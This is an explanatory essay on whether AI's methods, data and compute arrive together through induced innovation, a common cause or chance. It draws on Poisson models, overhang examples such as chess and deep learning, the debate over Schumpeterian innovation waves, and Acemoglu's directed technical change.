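# Induced innovation or chance: why AI's methods, data and hardware sometimes arrive together

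## What does it mean for AI's inputs to arrive together?

Developers build modern artificial-intelligence (AI) systems from three inputs: methods, data and hardware. Methods are algorithms, model architectures and training techniques, data are the examples a system learns from, and hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a policy paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". That computing power is usually called compute, meaning the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems.

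Progress in AI has sometimes jumped when a new method, a large dataset and cheap hardware became usable at about the same time. One explanation is induced innovation, the economists' term for invention steered by prices, scarcity or expected demand. On this view, cheap compute and investment lead people to develop the inputs that complement them, so we should expect all three to arrive together. The other explanation is that the inputs come from independent lines of research, whose timing doesn't depend on one another or on a shared cause, and that these lines sometimes coincide by chance. Choosing between the two explanations requires a careful definition of "arriving together".

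### One image classifier, three inputs

A program that names the object in a photograph typically uses a neural network, a large set of simple mathematical units with adjustable weights on the connections between them. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how such a network is trained. The weights start at random, the developer runs the network on one example image after another, and after each image the algorithm slightly strengthens the connections that push towards the right answer. Training needs both the algorithm and labelled photographs, because the algorithm corrects the weights by comparing the network's answers with the labels. Even with both, the millions of small corrections would take impractically long without fast hardware.

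AI's inputs depend on each other to different degrees, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) measured how much one method depended on data. The paper applied the Transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pictures by cutting each one into square patches and treating the patches as words. It compared the Transformer with the ResNet, a convolutional network whose design already assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. A Transformer has to learn most of this from examples. After training on ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the Transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After training on a Google collection of 303 million images, they scored higher. When trained on random subsets of that collection, one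 small Transformer did much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more.

This is what it means for two inputs to be complements: each becomes more valuable when the other becomes cheaper or better. Write V for the accuracy that a method reaches with a given dataset. The new method and the large dataset are complements if

$$V(\text{new},\text{large}) - V(\text{old},\text{large}) \;>\; V(\text{new},\text{small}) - V(\text{old},\text{small}).$$

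In the Transformer experiment, the left side is positive and the right side is negative, so the invention improved results for Google but worsened them for anyone with a small dataset.

Methods can complement compute in the same way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained Transformer language models and the older LSTM networks that Transformers displaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loose error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. At the compute levels of 2017 the estimated saving was about 77-fold, but this figure is less reliable because it extends a fitted curve well past the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters (adjustable weights). In the same study, refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 seemed to save about the same proportion of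 compute at every scale tested, as did a change of optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), so a laboratory with little compute gains proportionally as much from them as one with a lot.

The three inputs also don't combine in fixed proportions. The assumptions built into a ResNet replace some of the data that a Transformer needs. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, a more data-efficient training method soon made vision Transformers effective on ImageNet alone, without the 300 million images. Work on one input can therefore sometimes ease a shortage of another, and the more often it can, the less an advance depends on the inputs arriving together by chance.

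### Overhang

When AI inputs that need one another arrive at different times, they leave an overhang, in which one input has built up but nobody can use it fully because another is missing. The term originally referred to hardware. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies it to a world that already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software. The first such system would then have many copies almost at once. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems are expensive and rare.

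IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the online post *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's playing strength on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. By that estimate, an ordinary computer was powerful enough for championship chess three years before the match but lacked the method. The estimate could only be made in hindsight, however, and the programmers who found the better methods had years of faster machines to test them on. The post also reports that chess programs with neural networks lose more of their strength on slow hardware, so the size of an overhang depends on which method is eventually found.

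Methods can also accumulate before there is hardware to make good use of them. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) dates many of the key ideas behind today's neural networks to the 1960s through the 1990s. It holds that computers became powerful enough to train large networks on realistic problems only in the later 2000s, after two more decades of steady improvement in chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) attributes the end of much the same wait to a "hardware fluke" four decades after the first paper on backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust every weight in a many-layered network. Engineers had built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, but most were designed for logic programming and suited neural networks badly. Both papers describe methods that existed long before suitable hardware, but on the first account people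 could have foreseen the end of the wait, whereas on the second it depended on a chip that happened to suit neural networks.

### Three accounts of a coincidence

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in a book that appeared in 1956, worked out how to reason about events that occur together. His homely case, which Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes, is a room in which both lamps go out at the same moment. Nobody supposes that two bulbs happened to burn out; one looks for a blown fuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the general form. Suppose that events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that

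$$p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B).$$

Suppose two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Then either one causes the other, or an earlier event C causes both. In the second case, A and B are independent once we know whether C occurred. If A and B occur together no more often than independent events would, their occasional joint occurrence is luck.

AI's inputs might arrive together for three reasons. The first is inducement, in which one input prompts the development of another. For example, when chips become cheap, researchers who could not previously afford large networks start looking for methods that exploit them. A method then appears after a response lag, the time between one input becoming available and its complement arriving. The second is a common cause, such as a wave of investment, that speeds up several lines of work at once, even though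 the people collecting images pay no attention to the people designing networks. The third is that each line advances at its own pace and they align by chance.

Inducement and common cause would both lead us to expect inputs to arrive together, but they predict different orders of arrival. If cheap chips induce new methods, the chips come first in every episode. If an investment boom drives both, the boom comes first and the inputs can follow in either order, with a gap that depends only on how long each takes to finish. A dataset that precedes a method by a year cannot be a response to that method, but it can be a response to the same budget or to someone's expectation that such a method was coming.

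Cheap hardware makes these cases harder to sort, because hardware is an input and can also be the common cause of the other two. The fall in chip prices that lets a researcher train a larger network also spreads the digital cameras and websites from which someone else can assemble a dataset. Data and method then share a common cause, and cheaper hardware induced each of them.

A single coincidence can make a common cause likely without proving it. The encyclopedia discusses another of Reichenbach's examples, a theatre troupe whose two lead actors sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat together. Suppose the restaurant serves tainted food on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, against 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. Given a night on which both are ill, the probability of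 tainted food is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. This result depends heavily on how often the food is assumed to be tainted. If it were tainted on only 1% of nights, the probability would be about 39%. The inference to a common cause is sound for a pattern of repeated coincidences, but the history of AI offers only a handful.

If the food were tainted every night, the two actors would fall ill often but independently, and the manager would learn nothing about one from knowing that the other was ill. Similarly, a driver at a constant level makes coincidences more common but doesn't make arrivals cluster. A shared driver can explain why several inputs came in the same few years only if it changed around that time or crossed a level at which several lines of work became feasible together.

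### Arrival, release and multiple discovery

Inputs can arrive years apart and still be released together. If a capability needs a method, a dataset and hardware, and these become usable at times t_m, t_d and t_h, the capability becomes possible at

$$T = \max(t_m, t_d, t_h).$$

AI's methods, data and hardware can be combined only once the last of them becomes available. An observer who first sees all three working in one system may think they appeared at the same time by chance, even if two of them had been available for a decade.

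The Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggests that this is common. It lists six well-known advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari-playing software in 2015, and gives the ages of the key algorithm and dataset at the time of each. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used a twenty-year-old algorithm and a collection of documents updated one year before. Across the six, the algorithm was on average about eighteen years old and the dataset less than three. The dataset was 7 to 21 years newer than the algorithm in each case, which is a very slow response if the algorithm prompted the dataset.

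The sample is small, hand-picked and limited to successes, and it gives no dates for hardware, which may have been the last input to arrive in some cases. The choice of datasets is also biased. The Atari collection was the test used to measure the advance, so the advance could hardly have come before it. The essay's dates fit its conclusion that data held AI back, but they would look much the same if cheaper hardware had driven both the data collection and the revival of old algorithms.

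Release and arrival also differ in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the history of optical cables, where most new generations required one significant change but the step from the third to the fourth required three at once. That step came later than the others and brought faster growth.

The word "simultaneous" can also cause confusion, because it can describe either independent discoveries of the same thing or the arrival of different, complementary ones. Historians of science have long collected examples of the first kind, which they call multiples. Backpropagation is one. Understanding AI notes that others had found the basic idea before the 1986 paper that made it popular. A multiple suggests that if one discoverer had not found a method, another would have before long. It does not show that the dataset or the chips would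 have come in the same years, and for backpropagation both came decades later. A long list of multiples therefore cannot by itself settle whether complementary discoveries came together by luck.

### Observations that could tell the accounts apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on the choice. The table gives what each account leads one to expect.

| Observation | One input calls forth another | Common cause | Independent lines |
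|---|---|---|---|
| An input becomes cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI | Work on its complements rises afterwards | Work on several inputs rises, if that price is the driver | No change |
| Lags between arrivals | Same order each time; gap about as long as the complement takes to build | Either order; both inputs follow the driver | Any order and any length |
| Stated motives of the builders | They wanted to use the other input | They cite new money, cheap tools or a growing market | They cite a problem in their own field |
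| Others close to the same result | Several teams at work on the complement soon after the first input | Several teams at work on each input | Perhaps rivals within one line, few trying to join the lines |

Price shocks are the cleanest of the four because they are falls in price that progress in AI did not cause, but they are rare. Lags are easy to compute but hard to interpret, since a gap of fifteen years may mean either that nobody was responding or that the response was difficult.

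The motives of the people who built AI's inputs seem the most direct evidence of why those inputs arrived together, but they can mislead in both directions. Understanding AI reports that two people behind inputs to AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, were not thinking of neural networks: Nvidia's chief executive, whose company opened its graphics chips to general computing, and the computer scientist who led the building of ImageNet. This is evidence against one input having prompted another, but much weaker evidence against a common cause, because builders need not be aware of the conditions that made their work possible. The ImageNet team expected the labelling to take more than eighteen years until it found Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which cut the time to two. Motives reported many years later, by people who know how the story ended,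 are also somewhat less reliable.

When several teams are close to the same algorithm, more than one is likely to discover it independently, but that doesn't show they were close to combining it with the new data and chips. If several teams were already trying to train the algorithm on that data with those chips, that would mean the combination itself was close, whoever got there first.

The answer matters for forecasting sudden progress. If progress in one input prompts progress in the others, a fall in the price of one is a warning, and the response lag indicates roughly how much warning forecasters have. If inputs arrive together by chance, forecasters can at best estimate how often it happens, and an overhang may go unnoticed for decades. A temporary ban on AI development is one case where this matters. The usual worry is that chips would keep improving during the ban and that capabilities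 would leap when it ended. AI Impacts looked at several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies and found no good example of such a leap after a pause imposed from outside. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and rose quickly from 1963, once cars had jet engines that wartime aviation had developed. One explanation, which AI Impacts labels speculative, is that progress in an input depends on its customers. Record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines improved regardless. AI is one of the main markets for advanced graphics chips, so a ban that removed that demand would probably slow chip progress too, leaving a smaller hardware surplus when the ban ended.

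## How often would independent research lines line up by luck?

Inputs that arrive together are evidence of something more than luck only if they would rarely do so by chance. Estimating how often they would requires a model of unrelated arrivals. The standard one is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate.

### The Poisson process

*When games meet reality* (2012), a paper on the value of the games company Zynga, uses a Poisson process for the release of new games and builds it up from repeated coin flips. The same construction works for a research line. Imagine a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.1, flipped once a year, where heads means that the input arrives. The chance of no heads in two years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the input arrives within two years with probability 19%. Flipping every month, with a twelfth of the probability each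 time, gives 18.2%. As the flips become more frequent and each becomes less likely to succeed, the figure settles at 18.1%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t},$$

where λ is the rate, here 0.1 a year, and e is about 2.718. The average wait is 1/λ, or ten years.

A steady rate has no memory. A line that has produced nothing for twenty years is still, on average, ten years from success. The waits are also very uneven: about 63% of them are shorter than the average, and nearly a tenth last less than a year. The number of events N in a period with an expected count of μ follows the Poisson distribution,

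$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

If innovations arrive independently, at an average of one a year, 37% of years have none and 8% have three or more. A century would then contain, by chance, about eight years that look like bursts.

### Three inputs, independent and induced

Suppose that a capability needs a method, a dataset and a chip, each arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year. With three lines running, the first input takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, on average. Because the process has no memory, the other two lines are then no closer to success than they were at the start. Each delivers within the next two years with probability 18%, and both do so with probability

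$$(1 - e^{-0.2})^2 \approx 3.3\%.$$

After the first input arrives, the other two lines, each with a rate of 0.1 arrivals a year, take five years on average to produce the second. The last line takes another ten years on average, so the mean wait from first input to last is 15 years.

Now let the first arrival induce the others by raising each of their rates to 0.5 a year. The chance that both follow within two years becomes

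$$(1 - e^{-1})^2 \approx 40\%,$$

and the mean wait falls to 1 + 2 = 3 years. The figures also depend heavily on how long a gap still counts as "together".

| Time allowed after the first arrival | Independent lines (0.1 a year) | Induced lines (0.5 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.3% | 40% |
| 5 years | 15% | 84% |
| 10 years | 40% | 99% |

Independent lines meet within ten years as often as induced lines meet within two.

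A meeting within two years is about twelve times as likely under the induced model as under the independent one. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would, after seeing one such meeting, assign about a 92% probability to the induced model. If the inputs had not met in that time, the probability would have fallen only from 50% to 38%. Both calculations assume that the observer picked the case without knowing how it turned out. The famous episodes in AI violate that assumption, since people remember them partly because the inputs met.

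The rates are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from the history of AI. The Edge essay's six advances allow a rough check on the induced rate, because each had a gap of seven years or more between algorithm and dataset. If the algorithm had raised the dataset's rate of arrival to 0.5 a year, a gap that long would have had a probability of 3%, compared with 50% for an independent dataset. Six such gaps make such a fast response look unlikely, even though the sample was hand-picked.

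The model is unrealistic in other ways too. Researchers learn from failure, so a line of research that has run for twenty years is probably closer to success than a new one. Progress in chips hardly resembles coin flips, because their cost per calculation has fallen fairly steadily and engineers can roughly forecast when a network of a given size will become affordable. The model also gives each input a single arrival date, but a dataset may grow over many years, and inputs can partly replace one another.

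The induced variant also assumes that the other two rates rise immediately. If they stay at 0.1 for a year before rising to 0.5, the chance that both inputs arrive within two years falls from 40% to 20%.

A common cause can produce the same figures as inducement. If an investment boom raises all three rates to 0.5 a year and lasts long enough, the chance that the other two inputs follow the first within two years is again 40%. But the first input then arrives an average of eight months after the boom starts, compared with an average wait of 3.3 years if only the first arrival speeds up the rest. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires a date for the boom as well as dates for the inputs.

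### Many candidate lines

The 3.3% chance applies to three inputs that someone named in advance. A research field has many more lines than that, and a historian can look back and pick out whichever three happened to meet. Ten independent lines contain

$$\binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 120$$

different sets of three. Each set has a 3.3% chance that all its members arrive within two years of its first, so luck alone should produce about four such sets. They often overlap, since four inputs that arrive within two years make four sets of three by themselves. Even so, about half the time the very first three of the ten inputs to arrive do so within two years of one another.

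Most of these sets would be useless. If the ten lines are four methods, three datasets and three kinds of chip, only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 sets contain one of each, and we would expect about 1.2 of them to line up by luck. Many of those 36 wouldn't work either. Recorded speech, for example, does nothing for an image classifier. If one in six of the 36 would work, the expected number falls to 0.2. The estimate depends on how many combinations could have worked, which is hard to know because historians seldom write about combinations that never came together.

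The expected number of chance meetings also rises with a longer time window or more research lines. A historian who would have been equally impressed by a meeting within five years should expect about 19 of the 120 sets to qualify. Twenty lines contain 1,140 sets, of which about 37 would meet within two years, so a growing field should produce more chance meetings even if its lines don't influence one another.

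### What a common cause does to the counts

Three arrivals are too few to reveal a common cause, but a long record of arrivals might. In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts per period (their average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If a shared driver speeds up many lines in some periods and not in others, the expected count μ itself varies, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = E[\mu] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu).$$

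Suppose innovations arrive at an average rate of four per decade in half of all decades and one in the rest. The mean count per decade is 2.5, but the variance is 2.5 + 2.25 = 4.75. Statisticians call this excess of the variance over the mean "overdispersion".

We can't tell from overdispersion alone what caused it. *Negative binomial regression*, an online statistics guide, gives two reasons for it: unobserved differences in the rate, and events that make further events more likely. For research lines, the first corresponds to a common cause and the second to inducement, and the same counts can fit both.

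A rising trend can also look like a common cause that comes and goes. In *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005), de Groot and Franses fitted a Poisson model to the yearly number of major innovations from 1764 to 1976. Their model combines cycles with a trend that rises by about 1% a year, from roughly 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8. If innovations arrived independently at the trend rate alone, the yearly counts would have a mean of about 1.1 and a variance of about 1.6. Counts by decade would have a mean of about 11 and a variance of about 58. An analyst who overlooked the trend would mistake this excess of variance over the mean for strong bunching.

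### Do major innovations bunch in time?

Economists have argued over such counts since Joseph Schumpeter's *Business Cycles* (1939), which divided industrial history since 1787 into waves of about fifty years and traced each upswing to new industries opened by radical innovations. Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations bunch together nor explained why they should, as Kleinknecht (1987) recounts in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*. Schumpeter held that a radical innovation can set off a swarm of imitations and related improvements, which is close to inducement. According to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, later studies tested a different claim, that unrelated radical innovations cluster. Such clustering would suggest a common cause.

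Gerhard Mensch proposed such a cause in 1975. He listed what he called basic innovations, which *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* contrasts with his minor "improvement" innovations, and concluded that they clustered in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that firms keep selling their existing products while business is good and turn to radical innovations only when profits fall. His statistical evidence for the clustering was a runs test, which checks whether high and low counts are mixed as thoroughly as they would be in a random order. He also found that inventions were spread more randomly than innovations (their first commercial use). If he was right, the common cause affected when technologies were commercialized much more than when they were invented.

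Clark, Freeman and Soete (1981) criticized Mensch's data, which came from an existing collection of cases. According to Silverberg, its compilers never meant it to be a representative sample, and it dealt more with inventions than with innovations.

Kleinknecht tried to repair the evidence by pooling three lists, 311 cases in all, and counting an innovation once for each list that included it, because he thought the cases that several experts agreed on were the safest. He then moved the dates of the economy's known upswings and downswings back by twelve years, a lead taken from his earlier work on innovation data, and used t-tests to compare the average number of innovations in successive periods. On one of the three lists alone, the averages were 0.86 a year in 1861–1881, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–1927 and 1.44 in 1927–1962. Each change was statistically significant. Leads of ten and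 fifteen years gave similar results, as did a separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents, though somewhat more weakly. Before the middle of the nineteenth century he found only a steady increase.

The pooled count can make innovations look more bunched than they are, because it counts an innovation once for each list it appears on. An innovation on all three lists adds three to a single year's total. If every innovation were on all three, a steady Poisson process would show a variance three times its mean instead of equal to it. The single-list figures avoid this problem, so they are better evidence than the pooled sample he preferred.

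Silverberg considers the t-tests fatal to the method because they assume normally distributed data, while the right model of no clustering is a Poisson process. This seems to matter little for the single list. Its averages imply 18 innovations in the 21 years from 1861 and 37 in the 21 years from 1881, and a steady Poisson process would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time. His objection to the choice of periods is stronger. Random counts always contain stretches above and below the average, and an analyst who draws the boundaries knowing roughly where those stretches lie will find significant differences between them. Testing several leads doesn't solve this, because they all place the boundaries within a few years of one another.

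In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) used Poisson regressions, which did not require them to choose periods. They combined two of the lists that Kleinknecht had pooled, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists differed. They then fitted a curved trend to the yearly counts and tested whether a Poisson process around that trend was enough to explain them. A negative binomial model, which lets the rate vary at random around the trend, fitted significantly better, so some real clustering remained after allowing for growth. But they found no regular period in it, and no sign that a burst in one year made another more likely in the following years. The abstract concludes that those who believed in long waves driven by innovation clusters had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

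Using the same series, de Groot and Franses nevertheless reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They had tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the five that fitted best, which raises the same problem as the 120 sets of three. Even then, the 13-year and 34-year cycles fell short of the usual standard of significance. The other three had stronger statistical support, but a pure Poisson model understates the uncertainty when the counts are overdispersed. The combined cycle's low points matched economic troughs before 1850, but its high points matched them after 1883, a reversal that a mechanism like Mensch's would not produce.

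Mensch's list is still used. *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024) draws a 56-year wave through his counts of innovations by decade and finds the same wave in the discovery of the stable chemical elements. It acknowledges that personal bias may have affected what counted as an innovation. Two centuries also cover fewer than four such waves, too few to tell a regular cycle from irregular variation.

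The best-supported finding is thus that the rate of major innovation has varied irregularly around a rising trend. Common causes that come and go would produce this pattern, and it counts against the view that all major innovations are independent. It is weak evidence about inputs that need one another, because the lists mix innovations from every industry, most of them unrelated. A method could have prompted the creation of its dataset within a few years without visibly changing the yearly totals.

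Clusters can also form within a single line of research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a model in which a researcher makes either radical or incremental changes to a technology with many components. Each successful incremental improvement moves the search to another component, which gives a new chance of setting a record, so a radical change is followed by a run of further gains that eventually ends. The records cluster without a shared driver or a combination of separate inputs. Silverberg and Verspagen did not find that one burst leads to another, but this is compatible with the model because their lists leave out incremental improvements. A string of record scores on an AI benchmark could therefore come from one new method and its refinements, without new data or hardware.

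## Why would one cheap input call forth the others?

The rise in arrival rates from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which separated induced lines from independent ones, was an assumption. Economists have asked for most of a century why the arrival of one input should speed up invention elsewhere, and what direction that invention would take.

### Hicks and his critics

John Hicks gave the classic answer in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that a change in the relative prices of factors of production, such as labour and capital, spurs invention, particularly invention that saves whichever factor has become relatively expensive. He used this to explain why so many European inventions saved labour. Capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive. In AI, cheap chips make the other inputs used with them relatively expensive, including researchers'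 time and labelled examples, so we should expect inventors to look for ways to use less of them.

Hicks claimed that when an input became cheap, people would use more of it and also try to invent new methods. A laboratory that responds to cheap chips by training a larger network with a familiar method has done only the first, which is ordinary substitution.

W. E. G. Salter, in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), doubted that prices could direct the search in this way. He argued that when wages rise, an employer welcomes any advance that lowers total cost, and a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on labour. Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) recounts a stricter version of this objection from other economists. A competitive firm hires more of each factor until the last unit adds only as much to revenue as it costs. At that point a pound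 spent on any factor buys the same amount of output, so no factor is cheap or expensive for the firm.

Salter's argument can be answered if inventions save a percentage of an input, not a fixed sum. Suppose a firm spends £60 on wages and £40 on materials. An invention that cuts its use of labour by a tenth saves £6, and one that cuts its use of materials by a tenth saves £4. If wages rise by half, the first saves £9 and the second still saves £4. In 1964 Charles Kennedy built a theory on this reasoning. In it, a firm faces a frontier of possible improvements, on which it can save one input faster only by saving the other more slowly, and it chooses the point that cuts its costs most. If the frontier is a quarter-circle, the firm's rates of saving on labour and materials are in the same ratio as its spending on them, which is 1.5 to 1 before the wage rise and 2.25 to 1 after it.

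This example assumes that the firm keeps the same number of workers. If it can easily replace them with materials, its wage bill shrinks when wages rise, and it gains more by looking for ways to save materials. High wages therefore encourage labour-saving invention only where labour is hard to replace.

William Nordhaus criticised Kennedy's theory in 1973 for not explaining the frontier, the menu of improvements a firm can choose from. Nobody in the theory pays for research, so the menu is the same whether the economy employs many inventors or none. A firm's choice today also doesn't change what it can discover tomorrow. The theory could explain how firms choose among free improvements, but not why anyone would spend money looking for one.

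### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, avoided both objections by separating inventors from the firms that use their inventions. Inventors in his model pay for research, hold patents and sell machines, each of which works with only one input. A firm buying a machine may care only about total cost, as Salter said, but the inventor cares how many firms will buy it and what they will pay.

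Acemoglu had inputs such as skilled and unskilled labour in mind, but the equations also work for compute, C, and researchers, R. A_C is technology that augments compute, and A_R is technology that augments researchers. Technology augments an input if it has the same effect on output as having more of that input. Faster numerical libraries would raise A_C, and software that writes the code for a researcher's experiments would raise A_R.

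Two effects determine which kind of invention earns more. The price effect favours the scarce input: what it produces commands a higher price, so firms pay more for machines that help it produce. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because there is more of it for a new machine to work with. If the two inputs are otherwise alike, the profit from a compute-augmenting invention relative to a researcher-augmenting one is proportional to

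$$\frac{V_C}{V_R} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{A_C\,C}{A_R\,R}\right)^{-1/\sigma}}_{\text{price effect}} \times \underbrace{\frac{C}{R}}_{\text{market size}}.$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are hard to substitute for each other when σ is below 1 and easy to substitute when it is above 1.

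Suppose that compute per researcher rises tenfold and that σ is 0.5. Before technology responds, the market-size term rises tenfold, but the price term falls to 10⁻², or a hundredth, of its original level. Compute-augmenting inventions are then a tenth as profitable as before, relative to researcher-augmenting ones, so inventors in the model work only on technology for researchers. As A_R rises, researchers become less of a bottleneck and the price term recovers. If A_R has risen x-fold relative to A_C, the relative profit from compute-augmenting inventions is x²/10 of its original level, so the two kinds of invention are equally profitable again when x = √10, or about 3.2.

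For any σ, the same steps give the long-run result

$$\frac{A_C}{A_R} \propto \left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{\sigma - 1}.$$

With a tenfold rise and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, which is the 3.2-fold shift towards researchers. If σ is 1, the price and market-size effects cancel and the direction of invention doesn't change. Above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, so abundant compute leads inventors to augment compute further.

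More compute can make inventions that improve compute less valuable. If a laboratory's researchers can each design and interpret one experiment a week, but its chips could run ten per researcher, most of the chips are idle and faster ones would add very little. A tool that let each researcher handle three experiments a week would help immediately, because the chips to run them are already there. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) applies similar reasoning to adoption. In its model, a worker adopts an AI tool when it supplies what is scarce in the job, which may not be the task that fills most of the day.

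### Augmenting an input and favouring it

Technology that augments researchers can be biased towards compute. Economists call a technology biased towards an input if it raises the return to that input, meaning what one more unit adds to output, relative to the return to the other. In the laboratory with idle chips, the new tool is biased towards compute because each extra chip now has work to do. Technology that augments one input is biased towards the other when σ is below 1, and towards the input it augments when σ is above 1.

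The table shows the effects of a tenfold rise in compute per researcher in Acemoglu's model. The last two columns give the return to compute relative to the return to researchers, as a percentage of the original ratio.

| σ | Long-run shift in technology | Relative return to compute, technology unchanged | After technology responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold towards augmenting researchers | 1% | 3.2% |
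| 1 | None | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.2-fold towards augmenting compute | 22% | 32% |
| 2 | 10-fold towards augmenting compute | 32% | 100% |

The response raises the return to the input that became abundant, except at σ = 1, where nothing changes. Acemoglu (2016) states in *Directed Technological Change*, a set of lecture slides, that this holds under fairly general conditions. If σ is above 2, the effect is strong enough to give compute a higher relative return than it had when it was scarce.

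The slides also describe the market-size effect as often the more powerful of the two, which in this model means σ above 1. Estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1. If σ is 0.5, cheap compute directs inventors' effort to the scarce input that complements it. If σ is 1.5, it directs their effort to making compute more productive, and the scarce input gets relatively less attention.

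The formula gives the direction of the long-run response but not how long it takes. The size of the response also depends on how research builds on itself. In a second version of the model, past progress on one kind of technology makes further progress of that kind easier, to a degree measured by a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The exponent σ − 1 then becomes (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ). With δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the 3.2-fold shift towards researchers becomes 4.6-fold.

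The model also takes the amounts of the two inputs as given. That assumption fits researchers better than data, because people can collect more data when it is profitable. If labelled examples replace researchers in the model and σ stays at 0.5, a tenfold rise in compute per example raises the return to one more example a hundredfold relative to the return to compute, which gives people a strong incentive to build datasets. After inventors have found methods that get more out of each example, the rise is only about 32-fold. Cheap compute can therefore encourage people both to collect data and to invent data-saving methods, but doing either makes the other somewhat less urgent.

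### Visible bottlenecks

Rosenberg thought that prices explain little about which inventions appear and when. He argued that firms always want to cut costs, so this wish can't explain why they look for savings in one place and not another. Most managers want results soon and start from the equipment they already have, so they work on whatever is most obviously holding it back. He used the term "focusing devices" for circumstances that draw people's attention to a particular problem. The most common one in his examples is an imbalance between parts that have to work together.

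Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a new steel for cutting tools at the Paris Exposition of 1900. It stayed hard at much higher temperatures than older steels and could make heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a maximum of about 20. Existing lathes couldn't withstand the strain or drive the work fast enough. Over the following decade, manufacturers redesigned their frames, drives and controls, and the improvements went further than the steel required. For example, they replaced primitive belts and pulleys with gears that an operator could change with a lever. Rosenberg concluded that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

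Makers of bicycle wheels faced a similar imbalance in the early 1890s. A forming tool shaped the outside of a hub faster than ordinary drills could bore the inside, so they adopted a drill with a channel that carried oil to its cutting edges. Gunmakers had already used this drill on barrels, but the bottleneck in hub-making led people to bring it into the bicycle factory. An input built for other purposes may therefore join a new combination because someone went looking for it. In such cases, inducement may explain only when the input joined the others, not when it was invented.

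Strikes and wars had a similar effect. The engineer William Fairbairn wrote that he devised his riveting machine, patented in 1837, after his boiler-makers stopped work and he saw no prospect of an early settlement. Wages were only part of the motive, because such employers worried that work might stop altogether. During the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air. Rosenberg explains that such wartime efforts succeeded because the usual deterrent to innovation, not knowing whether a market exists, was absent. Everyone knew who had been buying nitrates and how much they needed.

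These cases are good evidence that bottlenecks can direct a search, but weak evidence of how often they do. Rosenberg conceded that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and nearly all of his end with a solution. A bottleneck that nobody overcame is less likely to appear in a history of invention. Recognizing a problem also doesn't make it quick to solve. James Watt knew that his steam engine needed a closely fitting piston, but on his first engine he had to fill the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only when he could use John Wilkinson's boring mill.

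### Technologies that improve each other

In Rosenberg's examples, one improvement usually exposes one problem. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1995, studied general purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. They define these as technologies that many industries use, that have a lot of room for improvement, and that make their users' own research more productive as they improve. Advances in chips and in software each make it more worthwhile to develop the other.

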